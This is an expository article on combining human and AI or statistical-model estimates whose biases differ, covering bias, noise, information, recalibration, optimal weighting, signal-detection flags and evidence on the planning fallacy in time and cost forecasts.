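# Combining human and AI judgments whose biases point in opposite directions

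## Bias, noise and information in human and AI estimates

A forecaster estimating how long a job will take, what it will cost or whether an event will happen may now have one estimate from a person and another from a statistical model or an AI system. Combining the two, most simply by averaging them, often gives a more accurate answer than using only one.

Suppose a manager expects a job to take 8 weeks, and a statistical model based on the firm's past jobs forecasts 13. The job takes 10 weeks. The average of the two estimates, 10.5, is off by half a week, while the manager's estimate is off by two weeks and the model's by three. Whether the manager needed the model depends on why the two estimates were wrong.

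If the manager's forecasts are consistently 20% too short, anyone with the manager's record could have divided 8 by 0.8 and arrived at 10 without the model. If the manager is right on average but happened to guess low this time, while the model happened to guess high, then the model's 13 helped as a second opinion from any comparable source would have. If the model's data included the slow deliveries of a supplier the manager had forgotten, then the 13 added information about this job that the manager's record could not have supplied.

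The 20% shortfall is a bias, which is a judge's average signed error over many cases. A judge can be a person, a model or an AI system, and "signed" means that overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative. The unlucky low guess is noise, or error that varies from case to case and is unrelated to the truth. The supplier's deliveries are added information, meaning information about the truth that is in one judge's answer but not in the other's.

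*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the differences with coins. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows neither result should answer 0.25. One who learns the result of the first toss should answer 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. This variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. A forecaster who learns the first result but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0.6 or 0. Those answers average 0.3 in the long run, which is too high, so they are biased. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also answers 0.5 or 0, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

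The informed forecaster and the confused one can give the same answer in a single round, so we can't tell them apart from the manager's 10-week job alone. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in forecasts of one event "difficult, arguably impossible". The remedy is to look at forecasts of many events.

The coins also show what is special about added information. If two forecasters both learn the first toss, they give the same answer. If one instead learns the second toss, each is still as well informed as before, but together they know enough to give the right answer. Averaging their answers combines this information poorly. When both tosses land heads, each forecaster answers 0.5, so the average is also 0.5, but the right answer is 1.

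### Bracketing, recalibration and complementarity

Two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it, as 8 and 13 do around 10. Larrick and Soll (2006) introduced the term in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* and pointed out that if two judges ever bracket the truth, averaging must beat the average judge on measures such as mean absolute error. Averaging may still do worse than the better judge. In the opening case, the two estimates miss by 2.5 weeks on average, while their average misses by only half a week. If the model had forecast 9 weeks, both estimates would have been too low, and their average would have missed by 1.5 weeks, the same as the average of the two misses. If it had forecast 10.2 weeks, the estimates would have bracketed the truth, but their average of 9.1 would have been much less accurate than the model alone.

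Bracketing is also weak evidence of bias, because two unbiased judges whose errors are symmetric and unrelated will bracket the truth about half the time. A gain from bracketing should be called offsetting only when it comes from biases that have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Recalibration means correcting one judge's answers from that judge's own past errors, with no second judge. Dividing the manager's 8 by 0.8 is the simplest kind. It sets a tougher standard for a combination than the judge's raw answers do, and the difference can be large. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, looked at forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0104. The best correction using the human forecasts alone cut this to 0.0052, and a combination with a language model's forecasts brought it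 to 0.0051. Someone who compared only the first and last of these figures would credit the AI with halving the error. (The combination was a cautious one, meant for a user who does not know how good the AI is, so a bolder rule might have got more out of it.)

A human-AI combination achieves complementarity when it does better than the better of the two alone. Bracketing doesn't guarantee this, but offsetting biases can produce it. If the manager's forecasts are always exactly 20% too low and the model's are always exactly 30% too high, their average is always 5% too high. The average is more accurate than either forecast, but less accurate than either would be after recalibration.

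In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct his figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean guess matched the ox's weight of 1,197 pounds, though one ox is too few to tell whether the crowd was unbiased or lucky. The modern literature dates from *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers using the past errors of each, and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed over 200 publications and called the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining, with simple averages often holding up well against more elaborate weights. Yet in Larrick and Soll's experiments, many people believed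 that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge, though fewer made this mistake when the estimates often bracketed the truth or the bracketing was easy to see.

### Three meanings of "opposite errors"

The idea that people and models err in opposite directions starts from two tendencies. The first is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own task even when similar past tasks overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the term in 1979.

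A conservative model is a statistical model that pulls its predictions towards the average of past cases, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose past jobs averaged 16 weeks, and the model's forecast is midway between that average and the length suggested by a job's own details. It then forecasts 13 weeks for a job whose details suggest 10, and 19 weeks for a job whose details suggest 22. The model overestimates short jobs and underestimates long ones, though it may have no bias on average across all jobs. If it is combined with an optimistic manager, it will offset the manager's optimism on short jobs, but on long jobs both forecasts will tend to be too low.

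"Opposite" biases can mean at least three things. The table shows two of them, using invented errors, in weeks, for two manager-model pairs over three jobs.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A: manager | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Pair A: model | +2 | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| Pair A: average of the two | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Pair B: manager | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Pair B: model | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
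| Pair B: average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pair A has average biases of opposite sign, and the true value always falls between its two estimates. But the model's forecast is always the manager's forecast plus five weeks, so it adds no information. Adding two weeks to each of the manager's forecasts would leave errors of −1, 0 and +1, which is slightly better than averaging the two forecasts.

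Error correlation is the degree to which two judges err in the same direction on the same cases, after removing each judge's own bias. In pair A it is perfectly positive, even though the biases are opposite. In pair B neither party has a bias to correct, but their errors are negatively correlated, so the model's estimate is too high when the manager's is too low. Together the two answers give the truth, which neither gives alone. Byun and Wilder build their theory on this kind of opposition. In their main model, human and AI errors both average zero, and negative correlation lets a person gain from the AI's answers without knowing exactly how accurate the AI is, as long as those answers track the truth to some minimum degree.

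Some answers, such as a diagnosis or a multiple-choice answer, can be wrong without being too high or too low. For these, "opposite errors" can only mean mistakes on different items. If a doctor is wrong on 10 of 100 scans and an AI is wrong on a different 10, they disagree on 20 scans, and their answers can't be averaged. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give 90 right answers on average, no better than either party alone, whereas always picking the right party would give 100. The gain therefore depends entirely on routing (sometimes called hybridisation), which means choosing whether to accept the human's or the AI's answer for each item, usually by confidence.

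In a yes-or-no check for faulty work, a reviewer flags an item when their suspicion of it reaches a threshold. This threshold is distinct from the reviewer's ability to tell good items from bad. A low threshold leads to false alarms and a high one to misses, so a human who flags too readily and an AI that flags too rarely have opposite biases of a sort. The distinction between threshold and ability matters for scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check reliably unaided. Some of these methods pair a human reviewer with an AI reviewer.

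Writing about human-AI teams often confuses these meanings. If doctors and the AI miss different cases, it does not follow that their biases cancel. Managers guessing low while the model guesses high does not show that each knows something the other does not.

### Why the source of the gain matters

Combining human and AI judgments might help mainly because biases cancel, because noise averages out, or because the combination pools information. For crowds of people, the main reason is fairly clearly that noise averages out. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, analysed probability forecasts from geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence community. They found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals forecasting a month ahead, averaging improved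 the expected Brier score (the mean squared error of probability forecasts) by 0.07 through lower noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 through greater bias and lost information. The 2021 paper had already found that even training meant to remove bias worked mostly by reducing noise.

I would not expect that answer to carry over automatically to a person and a machine.

People who forecast in the same way tend to share a bias, and averaging their forecasts does not remove it. A human and an AI may not share a bias, so their biases could offset each other. The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* finds that combining human and machine forecasts often improves accuracy, but it lists how to handle correlation between them among the field's significant gaps.

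Offsetting is fragile in practice because it depends on both parties' biases staying the same. If the manager of the 10-week job learns from past overruns and correctly forecasts 10 weeks while the model still forecasts 13, the average rises to 11.5 and the team's error triples from half a week to a week and a half. Replacing the model with a perfect one while the manager still forecasts 8 weeks also makes the team less accurate, since the average is then 9.

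AI systems change often, and their biases can change with them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of one language model trained with rewards based on different scoring rules. The version rewarded with the Brier score had the largest estimated gain in information, while another version had the largest estimated gain from changes in bias. A bias measured on an earlier version is therefore an unreliable basis for deciding how to balance human and AI judgments.

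People's estimates also change, notably when they see the AI's answer first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence, in which many forecasters privately consult a single authoritative source. A manager who sees the model's estimate of 13 before answering might say 12, and the average of 12.5 would then keep most of the model's error.

Recalibration avoids much of this dependence because it corrects each party using that party's own record, though the record needs updating whenever the party changes. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) similarly proposes eliminating any bias in the forecasts before combining them. Once the bias is gone, any further gain from a partner has to come from lower noise or added information.

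## The mathematics of combining two biased judgments

With squared error, we can calculate how much of a team's gain comes from biases cancelling. A judge's mean squared error is the square of the judge's bias plus the variance of the errors around that bias. Subtracting a constant from every answer can remove the bias but does not change the variance.

In an invented example, a human forecasts the length of building jobs 20 days too short on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 30 days. A statistical model forecasts the same jobs 10 days too long on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 days. The correlation between their errors is 0.3, so when the human's forecast is higher than usual relative to the truth, the model's tends to be as well. The human's mean squared error is 20² + 30² = 1300, and the model's is 10² + 20² = 500.

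### The error of a weighted average

Suppose a team gives the human's forecast a weight of w and the model's forecast the remaining 1 − w. The team's error on any job is then w times the human's error plus 1 − w times the model's. Call the human's bias h and standard deviation s, the model's bias m and standard deviation t, and the error correlation r. Squaring the team's error and averaging over many jobs gives

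mean squared error = (wh + (1 − w)m)² + w²s² + (1 − w)²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

The first term is the squared bias of the combination, and it is the only term through which opposite biases can reduce the error. The next two are the weighted variances. The last is the covariance term, which grows as the two judges' errors become more positively correlated.

With equal weights, the team's bias is −5 days, and its mean squared error is 25 + 225 + 100 + 90 = 440. This is lower than the human's 1300 and the model's 500, but subtracting 10 days from each of the model's forecasts would have lowered the model's error to 400 with no human involved.

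Does the human have anything to offer once the model has been corrected? Removing both biases makes the first term zero whatever the weights are. Setting the derivative of the remaining terms to zero gives the best weight for the human, a formula that Bates and Granger derived in their 1969 paper:

w = (t² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

Here the weight on the human's forecast is 220/940, or about 0.23, so the best rule moves the model's forecast 23% of the way towards the human's. This reduces the model's remaining mean squared error by about 13%, to about 349. The adjustment works because the gap between the two forecasts still helps predict the model's error after both corrections. A model forecast far above the human's is more likely than not to be too high.

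| Forecast | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, raw | 400 | 900 | 1300 |
| Model, raw | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Plain average, raw | 25 | 415 | 440 |
| Best-weighted average, raw (human weight 0.28) | 2 | 351 | 353 |
| Human, recalibrated | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Model, recalibrated | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Plain average, both recalibrated | 0 | 415 | 415 |
| Best-weighted average, both recalibrated (human weight 0.23) | 0 | 349 | 349 |

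The plain average has a mean squared error 60 lower than the raw model's, entirely because the two biases offset each other. Squared bias falls by 75, while variance rises by 15 because the human's judgments vary too much to justify half the weight. Once both judgments are recalibrated, the plain average is worse than the model alone. Any human weight between 0 and about 0.47 would have improved on the recalibrated model, so equal weighting is just outside the range that helps.

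With the right weights, the raw forecasts do almost as well as the corrected ones (353 against 349). This is partly luck, because the two biases cancel exactly at a human weight of one third, which is close to the best weight given the variances. Finding the right weight, 0.28, takes a record of past outcomes, and anyone with that record could have recalibrated the forecasts instead.

The result is much more sensitive to the error correlation. With uncorrelated errors the best-weighted pair would reach 277, and with a correlation of −0.3 it would reach 197. The human's best weight falls to zero at a correlation of two thirds, which is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and is negative above that. At 0.8 the best rule gives the human a weight of −0.24 and reaches 381, because the human's forecasts now help reveal an error that both judges share.

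### The recalibrated-member test

The useful comparison is therefore between the team and each recalibrated member. Opposite biases alone cannot make the team better than both, because they can at most bring its squared bias to zero, and recalibration does that for each member separately. To beat both, the team must have a lower error variance than either, which requires a second judge whose errors don't simply rise and fall with the first's. In the example, only the drop in mean squared error from 400 to 349 needs the human. It reduces the typical error from 20 days to 18.7, which may or may not be worth the human's time.

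The test depends on how good the recalibration is. Subtracting a constant does not fully correct a manager whose forecasts are always 20% short, or a conservative model. The model in the previous section that forecast 13 and 19 weeks has no average bias to subtract, but doubling each forecast's distance from the 16-week average would remove its shrinkage completely. If the model is corrected only by subtracting a constant, a team compared with it might get credit for removing shrinkage that a simple regression would have removed.

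The corrections and weights should also come from different cases than the ones used for the comparison. A pair of judges has more numbers to fit than a single judge, so testing both on the cases used for fitting would tend to overstate the pair's accuracy more.

### When offsetting is still worth having

Recalibration needs outcomes, which are often unavailable. *Partial Information Framework* points out that people who collect forecasts typically hand out a single questionnaire about future events, so they have no outcomes to check the forecasts against. Satopää and colleagues note that bias cannot be estimated in that situation, because it is an error relative to how often the events occur.

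In the building example, comparing the forecasts is enough to find that the model's are 30 days longer than the human's on average, but not how much of that gap comes from each judge's bias. Reliable information about the direction of each bias is useful even when the sizes are unknown. If there are good grounds for believing that the human's bias is negative and the model's is positive, the midpoint of their forecasts has a bias of at most 15 days in either direction, whereas choosing one judge risks a bias of up to 30 days.

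When two biases have opposite signs, the bias of their plain average is at most half the size of the larger one. It is smaller than both only if the larger is less than three times the smaller. For example, if the human's bias is −20 days and the model's is +5, the average has a bias of −7.5, which is worse than the model's alone. If both biases have the same sign, they don't cancel. A 30-day gap between the judgments doesn't rule this out, because biases of −40 and −10 also produce that gap, and their average is −25.

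Knowing the outcomes of a few past jobs can be enough to make offsetting unnecessary. If the model's owner estimates its bias from n past jobs and corrects for it, the mean squared error on a new job is 400 + 400/n, where the second term comes from uncertainty in the estimate. With three past jobs the error is 533, which is worse than the uncorrected model's. With ten it is 440, the same as the plain average's, and with more than ten it is lower. This assumes that the jobs are independent and the bias is constant.

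Finding the best weights takes more information than offsetting the biases does. It requires knowing how the two judges' errors relate to each other, which means having both judges' answers and the outcomes for the same cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Peng and colleagues that, without such data, no combination can be guaranteed to beat each party's calibrated predictions, except under restrictive conditions.

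### Separating noise from information

The variance of 400 left in the recalibrated model may come partly from noise and partly from missing information about the jobs. Satopää and colleagues designed the bias-information-noise (BIN) model to separate these two sources of error in probability forecasts.

In the BIN model, a yes-or-no event happens if an underlying total of everything that bears on it is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of this total from the signals they pick up, relevant or not. Bias is the difference between the average impression and the average total. Information is the covariance between impression and total, on a scale where 0 means knowing nothing and 1 means knowing everything. Noise is the variance of the impressions minus that covariance. The model assumes that the total and the impressions follow normal distributions.

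The coin game from the previous section illustrates the subtraction. A forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't realise that only one of them counts, and so answers 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The answers have the correct average, 0.25, so they are unbiased. Their variance is 0.1875 and their covariance with the outcome is 0.0625. Information therefore accounts for 0.0625 of the variance, or a third, and noise for the remaining 0.125.

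To make these estimates, the method has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, and their corrected forecasts would look the same as those of someone with less information and no noise. In a simulation, Satopää and colleagues represent untrained forecasters with an information level of 0.20 and a noise level of 1.00. By their formula, if these forecasters corrected themselves perfectly, they would be indistinguishable from noise-free forecasters with an information level of about 0.03. So once a judge is perfectly recalibrated, it is no longer possible to distinguish noise from lack of information by looking at the answers. The recalibrated-member test doesn't require that distinction, but a manager needs it to decide whether to buy better data or ask for more careful forecasts.

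The BIN model explains differences in accuracy by changing one component at a time. The order of the changes matters because the benefit of reducing bias depends on how much noise there is. The method therefore averages each component's contribution over all six possible orders, and these averages add up to the total change. Satopää and colleagues analyse a combined forecast by treating it as if it came from another forecaster. In a combination with three adjustable parts, recalibration accounted for essentially all of the bias reduction, as expected from the algebra above.

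The method needs a fair number of questions. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in the estimated components was always below 0.14 and usually well below 0.05. The components add up to the improvement implied by the BIN model, which may differ from the observed improvement. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the implied and observed improvements differed by roughly one to two percentage points of the original model's score.

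The BIN model reserves "bias" for forecasts that are too high or too low overall, and counts overconfidence and underconfidence as noise. A conservative model, which pulls every probability towards the average, could therefore be classified as noisy and unbiased, although its errors are predictable and simple to correct.

### Overlapping information

As the coin game showed, averaging combines separate pieces of information poorly, and choosing better weights doesn't fix this. Suppose past jobs averaged 16 weeks, and a manager and a model, both well calibrated and equally informed, each forecast 13 weeks for a new job. Any weighted average of their forecasts is also 13 weeks, even though their separate information can together support a shorter forecast.

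If both forecasts rest on the same fact, such as a small site, the best estimate is 13 weeks. But suppose the manager shortened the forecast because the crew is fast, and the model's forecast is shorter because the site is small. Each fact takes three weeks off the forecast that includes it, and neither forecast includes the other's fact. If the two facts are unrelated and their effects simply add up, the best estimate is 10 weeks, lower than both forecasts. If the forecasts share half of their information, the best estimate is 12 weeks.

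*Partial Information Framework* generalizes this. For calibrated forecasts, the variance of a judge's forecasts measures how much information the judge uses, and the covariance between two judges' forecasts measures how much of it they share. The paper also cites proofs that a true weighted average of calibrated forecasts never has the lowest possible expected squared error. So 349 is the best a weighted average can do in the building example, but a rule that can go outside the range of the two forecasts might do better.

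The opposite mistake is to count shared information twice. If the manager and the model both forecast 13 based on the same fact, someone who thinks they relied on separate facts will answer 10 when the right answer is 13. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues study it in a theoretical model of a person advised by an AI. They define the benefit of advice as the value the AI's information adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty is larger than the added value, the advice does harm even though it is informative.

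The effect of improving the AI depends on the amount of overlap. With little overlap, a weak AI helps even a person who double-counts. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's judgments worse, but a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the best decision-maker switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and the person never learns to use it better, though that last assumption seems pessimistic for someone who gets regular feedback.

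### Testing for added information

Amin and colleagues define a source's marginal value as the best performance achievable with both sources minus the best achievable with the other source alone. With squared error, and counting only weighted averages, the human's marginal value in the building example is 400 − 349, or about 51. A source's marginal value can be very different from its value alone. In Amin and colleagues' example of a rare disease, neither the doctor nor the AI can ever be confident enough to justify treatment, but the two together can, so each has marginal value despite being worthless alone.

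Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) turn the same idea into a procedure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. An analyst trains one algorithm to predict the truth from the human's decisions alone, and another to predict it from the human's decisions and the AI's predictions together. For each case, the analyst works out the best decision under each prediction, then averages the difference in payoff across cases. The first algorithm is in effect a thoroughly recalibrated human, so this comparison is one half of the recalibrated-member test. Swapping the roles of human and AI gives the other half. The analyst has to check both algorithms on fresh data, since one that fits the old cases too closely will indicate information that isn't there.

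The value of information also depends on the payoffs. In one of their examples, getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, so carrying one is better when the chance of rain is above one third. News that raises the chance from 10% to 20% is informative about the weather but has no value for this decision, because the chance is still below one third.

An online experiment with 421 participants tested whether the measure predicts which AI makes the better partner. Participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Two features of each house were disguised so that people could barely interpret them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, while the other used only the four that people could understand. The AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. By the measure,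 though, the first had much more to add to human judgment, at 4.6 percentage points of error compared with 2.0 for the second.

People gained slightly more from the first AI. Their average error fell by 6.24 percentage points with it and by 5.96 with the other. When the screen also highlighted the features through which the AI was adding information, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. The measure therefore ranked the two AIs correctly, but without the highlighting, people missed most of the first AI's potential advantage. The task was designed to include complementarity, so the result shows that the measure can work but not how often real AIs have something to add.

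Guo and colleagues also reanalysed data on people detecting deepfake videos, and found that even more of the available information went unused. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information's total value, and people's own judgments about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses the measure as a training objective, so that language models learn to point out signals that decision-makers have not used.

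*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tests whether people can distinguish cases that look the same to algorithms. The analyst first chooses a class of algorithms, such as all those that a hospital could realistically use, and then sorts the cases into groups within which no algorithm in the class has a covariance with the outcome above some small number α. If the human's predictions still covary with the outcome inside such a group, the human is contributing information that no algorithm in the class can.

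Their main theorem states that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, a simple regression on the human's predictions within a group has a squared error lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least four times the squared covariance minus 2α. A second theorem, for algorithms that give yes-or-no answers, shows that if the covariance exceeds √(α/2) in even one group, no algorithm in the class can account for everything the human's prediction reveals.

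Alur and colleagues applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But every algorithm answered "yes" for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total. In this group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients while identifying 84.0% of the sick ones. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so a doctor who could also examine the patient might add more.

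The answer depends on which algorithms the analyst allows. Eight algorithms are a small class, and a ninth might have captured the information the radiologists used. In a second task, people looked at photos of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The class here was the infinite set of decision trees up to five levels deep that use 33 features of the photos. The algorithm fitted to this class was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. But people's guesses still carried information within every set of photos to which the algorithm gave similar scores, so they could be worth consulting despite being less accurate.

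### When the AI's quality is uncertain

All of these tests require known outcomes. A scientist may instead ask a new language model to forecast experiments that nobody has run. The scientist has a record of their own forecasts and can collect as many of the model's as they like, but cannot check how well the model's forecasts predict the outcomes. Byun and Wilder ask when the scientist can still be certain that using the model will help.

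In the main setting, the human's forecasts are already recalibrated, and the errors follow normal distributions. The user adds a small multiple of the AI's answer to the human's forecast. This helps if the AI's answer covaries positively with the human's error and the multiple is small enough. The user doesn't know this covariance, but may be willing to assume a lower bound, δ, on the covariance between the AI's answers and the truth, and an upper bound, γ, on the covariance between the human's and the AI's errors.

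If δ is above zero and γ is zero or less, some multiple is guaranteed to help, however good or bad the AI turns out to be within those limits. If γ is positive, a guarantee exists if and only if

γ < δ × (variance of the human's forecasts for a given truth) / (total variance of the human's forecasts)

The guaranteed reduction in mean squared error is the square of the difference between the two sides, divided by the variance of the AI's answers. The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is unrelated to the truth. It is small for a good forecaster, so the better the human is, the lower the error correlation must be for the guarantee to hold.

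Suppose the human's mean squared error is 50, the fraction is one half, the AI's answers have a variance of 100, and δ is 40. If the errors are uncorrelated, the user is guaranteed a mean squared error of at most 46. If γ is 10, that limit rises to 49, and if γ is 20, no improvement is guaranteed. If the errors oppose each other and γ is −10, the limit falls to 41.

Because the user can observe how the AI's answers covary with the human's forecasts, the equations in Byun and Wilder's proof reduce the inequality to a comparison of two covariances. Even in the worst case, the AI's answers must covary more with the truth than with the human's forecasts. An AI that mostly repeats the human's forecasts fails this condition, however accurate it looks.

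The condition is so demanding because a user who doesn't know the AI's quality can't tell whether to add its answer or subtract it. When the user does know the quality, any signal that is not redundant with the human's can reduce the error, even if the errors are strongly correlated. The right weight on a judgment may be negative, as it was for the human's in the building example at a correlation of 0.8.

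Byun and Wilder extend the positive result for opposing errors to distributions that are not normal, as long as the AI's answers rise steadily with the truth. They also find that the same inequality is enough for yes-or-no decisions about whether to invest in a project, though it guarantees only that the user will do no worse on average, and better if the AI exceeds the minimum. The guarantee is always relative to the human alone, so it does not establish complementarity, because an AI of unknown quality might be better than the team. It may not often apply to current systems, since human errors were positively correlated with language models' errors in both of the forecasting datasets Byun and Wilder examined.

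### Yes-or-no flags

A similar separation is possible for reviewers who flag faulty work, though their errors aren't measured in days. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, assumes that each item arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average, but the distributions for faulty and sound items overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones, and is written d′ ("d-prime"). Moving the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags an item, doesn't change d′.

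Suppose half of the items are faulty, and a human and an AI both have a d′ of 1. Good items arouse an average suspicion of 0, and faulty ones an average of 1. The human flags everything above 0, which catches 84% of the faulty items but also flags 50% of the good ones. The AI flags everything above 1, which catches 50% of the faulty items and flags 16% of the good ones. Both are right 67% of the time.

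Settling their disagreements by coin toss offsets these opposite biases, so the pair flags exactly half of the items, which is the correct share. But the pair is right only 67% of the time. Either reviewer working alone would be right 69% of the time if that reviewer's threshold were moved to 0.5.

To do better than 69%, the team needs a second signal. If the two reviewers are equally good and the team averages their suspicion levels, the distance between faulty and good items stays the same while the spread shrinks. Averaging multiplies d′ by √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the two reviewers' suspicion levels among items of the same kind.

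| Correlation of suspicions | d′ of the average | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.69 | 80% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 70% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 69% |

Teams often have only the reviewers' flags, not the suspicions behind them. A common rule is to flag an item if either reviewer does. With both thresholds at 0.5 and uncorrelated suspicions, this catches 90% of the faulty items, compared with 69% for one reviewer. But it also flags 52% of the good items instead of 31%, so overall accuracy stays at 69%. One reviewer could also catch 90% by lowering their threshold, but would then flag 62% of the good items. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces false alarms by ten percentage points at the same catch rate. A study that reports only how many more faults a team caught can't show whether the team was better at telling faulty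 items from good ones or just flagged more items.

The X-ray results can be read the same way. Among the 148 patients whom every algorithm flagged, the three radiologists identified 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the sick patients, and cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the healthy ones. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond to d′ values of about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The third radiologist flagged patients far more readily than the second but was about as good at telling sick from healthy, since the sample is too small to make much of the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. All three radiologists could tell these patients apart to some extent, whereas the algorithms' yes-or-no answers were the same for every patient. But those answers come from applying a threshold to a score, and if an algorithm's scores varied among the 148 patients, a higher threshold might have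 cleared some of the healthy ones without a radiologist.

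## Records of time and cost estimates by people, statistical models and AI agents

Comparing past estimates with actual times and costs shows whether the biases of people and machines have opposite signs. There are many records of people's estimates, and they mostly show optimism. There are fewer for statistical models and AI agents, which overestimate or underestimate depending on how long the job is and whose time they are forecasting.

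### Optimism about one's own work

Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to the kind of information planners use. Planners who take the "inside view" add up the time each step of the job should need, while those who take the "outside view" ask how long similar jobs have taken. The inside view leaves out most delays because plans don't allow for problems such as a burst pipe or a lost permit, but the durations of past jobs already include such delays. Kahneman and Tversky thought that neglecting such past outcomes was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting.

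In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a study of 37 students who forecast how long they would need to finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, so the forecasts were 39% too short. About 30% of the students finished in the time they had predicted. When asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as possible, they gave answers that averaged 48.6 days, still a week less than the actual average. In another study, students named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project, but only 13%, 19% and 45% had finished by those dates.

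A survey published in 1997 found that Canadian taxpayers posted their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted. They remembered their past record accurately but expected to be quicker this time, which suggests that the error was not mainly due to forgetting. Michael Roy and colleagues argued in 2005 that people underestimate how long past tasks took and base their forecasts on those faulty memories. People who misremember in this way would need written records to recalibrate their forecasts, whereas the taxpayers could have corrected theirs from memory.

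This optimism is specific to people's own tasks. Outside observers tend to overestimate how long someone else will take. A planner and a colleague estimating the planner's task may therefore have opposite biases even without AI. A manager forecasting a subordinate's work may overestimate, as a cautious model would, so "people are optimistic" is too broad an assumption for designing a human-AI team.

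### Error, skew or strategy

Large public projects overrun too, and researchers disagree about why. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, the average overrun was 28%, and overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg's team argued that forecasters who were merely mistaken would have learned, and concluded that planners were deliberately understating costs to get projects approved.

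Planners do have an incentive to deceive, since they often have a stake in approval and find it easier to get forgiveness for an overrun than permission for a realistic budget. Small-scale support comes from an experiment published in 2006 by Stephanie Pezzo and colleagues, in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. But failure to learn is weaker evidence of deceit than it looks, because the Canadian taxpayers also failed to learn and had little reason to deceive anyone.

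A planner who always forecasts the most likely duration can be too low on average, even with perfect knowledge of the odds. Suppose a job takes 10 weeks 80% of the time, and 30 weeks when something serious goes wrong. A forecast of 10 weeks is usually exactly right, but the average duration is 14 weeks, so the forecast has a bias of −4 weeks. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb has made a similar argument, that random events cause far more delays than early finishes.

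Nobody has settled how much of the overrun comes from honest error, deliberate underestimation or skewed delays, and the answer affects what a second judge can do. If planners make honest errors, raising every forecast by a fixed percentage should work for as long as they keep making the same mistake. If they underestimate deliberately, they can lower their figures further once they learn that someone will raise them or average them with a model's. These planners also know more than their forecasts reveal, so better incentives might improve the estimate more than a model would. If delays are skewed, the forecast is a sound estimate of the typical duration, which is shorter than the average, and it may be enough to ask planners for the average instead.

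### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and compares the new project with that distribution. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI adapted the method for transport planning in 2004, and the UK Department for Transport published it as guidance. Their version uses past overruns to set an "uplift", a percentage to add to the planner's estimate, so it recalibrates planners as a group.

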